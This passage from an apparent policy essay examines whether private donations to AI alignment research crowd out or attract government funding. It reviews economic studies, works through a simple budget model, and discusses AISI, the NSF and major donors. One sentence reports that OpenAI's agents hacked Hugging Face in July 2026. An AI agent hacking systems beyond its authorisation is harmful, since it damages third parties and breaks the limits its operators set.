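Even this would not show that governments should move money from hospitals or vaccines to alignment research. Coefficient Giving's claim about the cost-effectiveness of the grants it offers other donors has the same limitation, because it compares AI grants only with other AI grants. To compare alignment research with its other spending, a finance ministry would need an estimate of how much a dollar of research reduces the risk, with the assumptions stated. Pay and staff numbers would help to check that estimate.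 If a funder doubled its budget and the same people did the same work for higher salaries, the extra money would have done very little to reduce the risk.

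## Does private money let governments off paying?

Donors may be part of the reason governments spend so little on alignment research. A finance ministry that sees private money paying for a subject can spend its own money on something else. Economists call this crowding out, and they call the opposite effect, when one payer's money attracts another's, crowding in. The balance between the two matters to donors because a gift that makes governments cut back adds less research than its size suggests.

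### Why one payer's money may replace another's

The theory started with private givers. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, found that total voluntary giving to a public good stays the same when income moves from one giver to another, even if one is much more willing to give than the other.

Suppose each unit of the public good costs one dollar. A giver keeps giving until her next dollar is worth the same to her whether she gives it or spends it on herself. That point depends on how much she has for herself and on the total, G, that everyone gives, but not on who gave it. Her spending on herself is therefore a function of the total, c₁(G), and the same is true of the other givers. If Y is the combined income of all n givers, their budgets add up to

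Y − G = c₁(G) + c₂(G) + … + cₙ(G).

Only combined income appears in this equation, so moving income between givers can't change G. For example, suppose Ann gives $300 and Ben gives $200. If $100 of Ann's income moves to Ben, Ann will give $200 and Ben will give $300, and both will spend as much on themselves as before.

The result holds only if Ann and Ben are both giving already and Ann loses no more than the $300 she gives. Warr's proof also doesn't extend directly to people who pay for several public goods at once. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) showed that larger transfers can change who contributes, and that the total then changes too.

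Taxes can have the same effect as transfers. Suppose the government taxes Ann and Ben $50 each and spends the $100 on a public good they both already give to. If they care only about the total, each will give $50 less, and the total won't change. Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, thinks few donors care only about the total. Many get a "warm glow" from giving, or want other people to see them as generous, and paying a tax gives them neither. They will cut their gifts by less than $50, so the total rises.

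### A government that responds to donors

In the alignment case, the question is whether the government cuts back when donors give. Suppose a government has a budget B of $1,000 million to divide between alignment research and everything else. It puts a weight of a on research and 1 − a on everything else. If it spends g on research and donors give F, it chooses g to maximise

(1 − a) ln(B − g) + a ln(F + g).

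The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra dollar worth less than the one before. The government does best when its next dollar is worth the same in both uses:

(1 − a) / (B − g) = a / (F + g).

Solving for g gives

g = aB − (1 − a)F,

or nothing if that is negative. The table shows the results for a government that puts a weight of 0.1 on research.

| Donors give ($ millions) | Government pays | Total for research | Added by the gift |
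|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 50 | 55 | 105 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 110 | 10 |
| 200 | 0 | 200 | 100 |

A gift of $50 million adds only $5 million to research, because the government moves $45 million of its own research funding to other spending, such as roads and hospitals. In effect, the gift is a small increase in the whole budget, and a tenth of that increase goes to research.

Once donors give about $111 million, the government pays nothing, so every further dollar from donors adds a full dollar to research. But the government's spending no longer shows what it would have paid alone. If donors give $200 million, governments with weights of 0.01 and 0.16 both pay nothing, though without donors the first would have spent $10 million and the second $160 million.

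The model assumes that donors' research is a perfect substitute for the government's own, which is probably wrong for alignment. A government may want its own experts to advise ministers, and ministers may want credit for a national programme. If the government values a dollar of donors' research at only 50 cents of its own, a $50 million gift leads it to cut its spending by $22.5 million instead of $45 million.

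The terms of a gift also affect how much a government spends. Suppose donors offer 50 cents for every dollar the government spends. The government in the model still pays $100 million, the donors pay $50 million, and research gets $150 million. The same $50 million adds ten times as much as it did without conditions. Another formula would give different numbers, but a matching offer always gives the government more reason to keep spending than an unconditional gift of the same size. Open Philanthropy gave the NSF a fixed sum for SLES.

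Gifts made to a public agency may also be harder to displace than gifts made to outside researchers. Economists call this the flypaper effect, because the money tends to stick where it lands. An agency usually has to spend a gift on the subject it was given for, but it can still put less of its own money into similar work.

### How a gift might attract public money

Private money can also make a government want to spend more. Andreoni describes how this works among donors. When a charity plans an expensive project, such as a new building, no single donor may be able to pay for it, and nobody wants to give if it might never happen. Fundraisers therefore often raise about 30% of the money from a few large donors before announcing the campaign, which reassures later donors that the project will go ahead. A large gift may also be a sign that someone who knows the charity well thinks highly of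 it.

A ministry with few AI experts could treat a donor's grant as a sign that the work is worth funding. Private grants can also pay to train researchers whom a public body later hires, or start an institution that a government would not have built from scratch.

In the model, this is an increase in the weight the government puts on research. If a $50 million gift raises the weight from 0.1 to 0.15, the government pays $107.5 million, slightly more than it would have paid without the donors. Public spending increases only if the weight rises above about 0.143. The gift has to change officials' view of the research a good deal, because it also gives them a reason to cut back.

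### How donors respond to government grants

Most of the evidence is about how public money affects private giving, which is hard to measure because some events increase both. In Andreoni's example, both donors and the government want to give more to the Red Cross after a natural disaster. A researcher who simply compared the two would wrongly conclude that public grants attract gifts. Economists often address this with an "instrument", something that affects one source of money without directly affecting the other.

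Abigail Payne estimated in 1998 that private giving to a charity fell by about 50 cents for every extra dollar of government money. She and James Andreoni later studied more than 8,000 American charities and found a fall of about 75 cents for every dollar of grants. About 70% of that fall happened because the charities did less fundraising. Many charities set a target for the year and stop asking for money once they reach it.

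In a study of more than 13,000 Canadian charities over more than 15 years, the two economists found that a dollar of government grants reduced private giving by nearly a dollar. Again, most of the fall came from weaker fundraising. But people who gave directly, rather than through a gala dinner or similar event, gave more after a charity received a grant.

Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith found the opposite overall effect in Britain. They analysed more than 5,000 applications for National Lottery grants of over £60,000 between 2002 and 2005. A panel scored each application and then met to choose the winners, so a charity sometimes lost to another with a similar score. They compared how donations changed at winning and losing charities. Winning a grant increased a charity's total income, and there were signs that it attracted other money. The effect was strongest for charities with incomes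 below £1 million a year, and it lasted well beyond the year of the award.

*Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* (Heutel, 2012) also found crowding in, using several years of tax returns from a large set of American nonprofits. The effect was larger for younger charities, which fits the signalling theory because donors know less about them. The reason this result differs from the 75-cent fall is unclear, though the two studies used different samples and methods.

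IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* reviews this literature and concludes that the evidence is mixed. Outside laboratory experiments, it finds hardly any sign that public spending displaces most private giving, which is hard to reconcile with the Canadian result.

These studies are an imperfect guide to alignment research. Donations in Canada and the United States fell mainly because charities stopped asking the public for money, whereas an alignment lab usually applies to a handful of professional grantmakers. The British result is more relevant, since both the Lottery and the Alignment Project score written proposals. A public grant might therefore help a new alignment group raise private money.

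### How governments respond to donors

Far fewer studies measure the effect of private gifts on public spending, and the two clearest results conflict. Heutel used the same tax returns and found no evidence that private donations changed government grants.

In *Government Free Riding in the Public Provision of Higher Education* (2012), a study of more than 1,000 public colleges and universities in the United States, Sav found that states cut their funding by 83 cents for each dollar that private donors gave. Earlier estimates were 45 cents for the 1960s and $1.07 for the 1980s. Research universities that award doctorates lost about 71 cents per dollar donated. In a companion article, *Private Giving Crowding Government Funding in Public Higher Education*, Sav used an instrumental variable for private giving to estimate how state funding responded.

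The difference may come from who pays. A state government funds the same colleges every year and can see how much each one raises, so it can easily adjust its own funding. The nonprofits in Heutel's data deal with many agencies, and an agency that judges project proposals may not know or care what else an applicant receives.

AISI and the NSF choose alignment projects through competitions, where an applicant's private income may make little difference. But the finance ministry that sets AISI's budget is more like a state legislature, because it can ask whether donors already fund the subject. Private money may therefore be more likely to crowd out public money when a government decides how much to spend than when an agency decides which projects to fund.

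Studies of science funding mostly ask whether public money drives out private money. Diamond (1999), in *Does Federal Funding "Crowd In" Private Funding of Science?*, found that federal spending had not done so in the past, although he called his estimates preliminary.

*University R&D Funding Strategies in a Changing Federal Funding Environment* reports that between 1998 and 2003, when Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, each federal dollar brought American universities another 26 cents of research money from other sources. From 2006, when federal grants were harder to win, the more research-intensive universities used other money to keep their spending steady, but total spending fell at less research-intensive ones. This suggests that only stronger institutions can replace lost public money.

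The effect also depends on the kind of institution and gift. According to Heutel, Payne's *Measuring the Effect of Federal Research Funding on Private Donations* (2001) found that federal research money attracted donations at research universities but displaced them at teaching colleges. Gannaway, Heutel and Price's *Research grants crowding out and crowding in donations to higher education* examined every private gift to one large public university from 1938 to 2012. After NSF research grants, the university received more gifts, but the average gift was smaller. Other federal research money had no detectable effect.

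Large private gifts and large public budgets can exist side by side. Philanthropy provides almost 30% of the yearly research money at leading American universities, according to *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities*, and federal research funding rose enormously as that share built up. But federal funding might have grown even faster without the gifts.

### Signs of crowding out in alignment funding

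No British, Canadian or American official appears to have given private funding as a reason to spend less on alignment research. This is only weak evidence that crowding out has not happened, because officials rarely explain why they never proposed a programme, and an idea that a finance ministry rejects in private may leave no public record.

The timing is better evidence for the early years. In 2015 Open Philanthropy's survey listed no government among the funders of work on AI risk, but donors were giving only a few million dollars a year. In the model, a government never cuts its spending by more than donors give, so even complete crowding out would have cost the field no more than those few million. Private donations therefore can't explain why governments were not spending tens of millions.

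Crowding out could be much larger now, but the rate for alignment is probably below the 71 cents per dollar that Sav found at research universities. At that rate, governments would have cut about $111 million in response to Coefficient Giving's $157 million in technical grants in 2025. That is roughly as much as the cautious count of all their AI safety spending that year ($106 million), so they would have to have been ready to spend about twice as much as they did. There is no known plan on that scale, although some plans may not have been published.

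The NSF had fixed the end date of SLES before donors' spending took off, so the programme didn't end because donors had taken over. Coefficient Giving more than tripled its technical grants the year after the last SLES awards. Federal cuts to science in general may help to explain why nothing replaced the programme, and alignment donors can't have caused those cuts.

AISI said that a second round of the Alignment Project was unlikely in 2026 but gave no reason, which makes the decision harder to interpret. Officials may have thought another round mattered less after Resolution announced its much larger private grant in July. They may also have struggled to organise it after Geoffrey Irving left AISI, or wanted to save money because AISI's planned budget was slightly lower. The Treasury's promise of extra money for AISI in October suggests that private funding has not made Britain lose interest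 in the subject.

Crowding out could also happen without any official deciding to spend less on alignment. A lab with a large private grant may not apply to a public agency, especially if the agency takes months to decide and pays in arrears. The agency's budget would stay the same, but the money would go to someone else, perhaps in another field. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens.

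### Signs of crowding in

LawZero is the strongest candidate for crowding in, and AISI's work on AI control is another. In both cases public money followed private money, but that doesn't prove the private money caused it. LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, was already one of the world's best-known AI researchers, and Canada also wanted more computing capacity at home. The Canadian and German governments might have funded him without the donors. The early gifts probably helped, because they gave him an organisation and a research plan that officials could examine, but this is conjecture.

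As in Andreoni's Red Cross example, the broader rise in public and private spending may have a common cause. AI models have become much more capable, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Such events can make both donors and ministers more willing to pay for safety research, even if neither group considers what the other is doing.

A method like the one in the British lottery study could separate the two explanations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders score every applicant, so a researcher could compare those just above the funding cut-off with those just below it. If the funded group later won more government grants, the private money probably helped. But there may be too few applicants near the cut-off to detect anything but a very large effect.

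### Do donors and governments compete for staff?

Researchers have moved in both directions between donor-funded and public work. Joseph Bloom went from a Manifund grant to a job at AISI, though AISI might have found him anyway. Irving went the other way, from AISI to Resolution.

Two careers can't show which direction is more common, but they show why looking only at budgets may miss part of the effect. Suppose a public institute spends £30 million a year on 300 researchers who each cost £100,000. If private offers raise the going rate to £120,000, the same budget pays for only 250, and the government gets a sixth less research.

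Resolution's high salaries make this a real possibility. But they may also draw people into alignment from other work, and some of those people may later join a public institute.

### Could governments rely on donors?

Even if donors have not driven governments out, evidence from other fields suggests that ministers should not count on them to cover the cost from now on. Desjacques (2026), in a research note for charity staff, warns that private donations are unlikely to replace public funding after cuts. Diamond's results also suggest this, because if federal money did not displace private money in the past, cutting it would probably not bring private money back.

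*Science Philanthropy's Implications for American Leadership in Innovation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, is more optimistic, arguing that philanthropy has significantly made up for nearly flat federal spending on research in recent years. But the gifts might have grown just as fast if federal spending had risen.

Alignment research is unusual because donors could afford to replace today's public spending. By the cautious count, government spending on AI safety in 2025 was less than a fifth of what private donors gave. But there are few donors, and the collapse of FTX showed how quickly their money can disappear. In the model, a government would immediately restore its full $100 million if the donors left. A real government would first have to approve a budget and hire people who could judge the research, which could take years.
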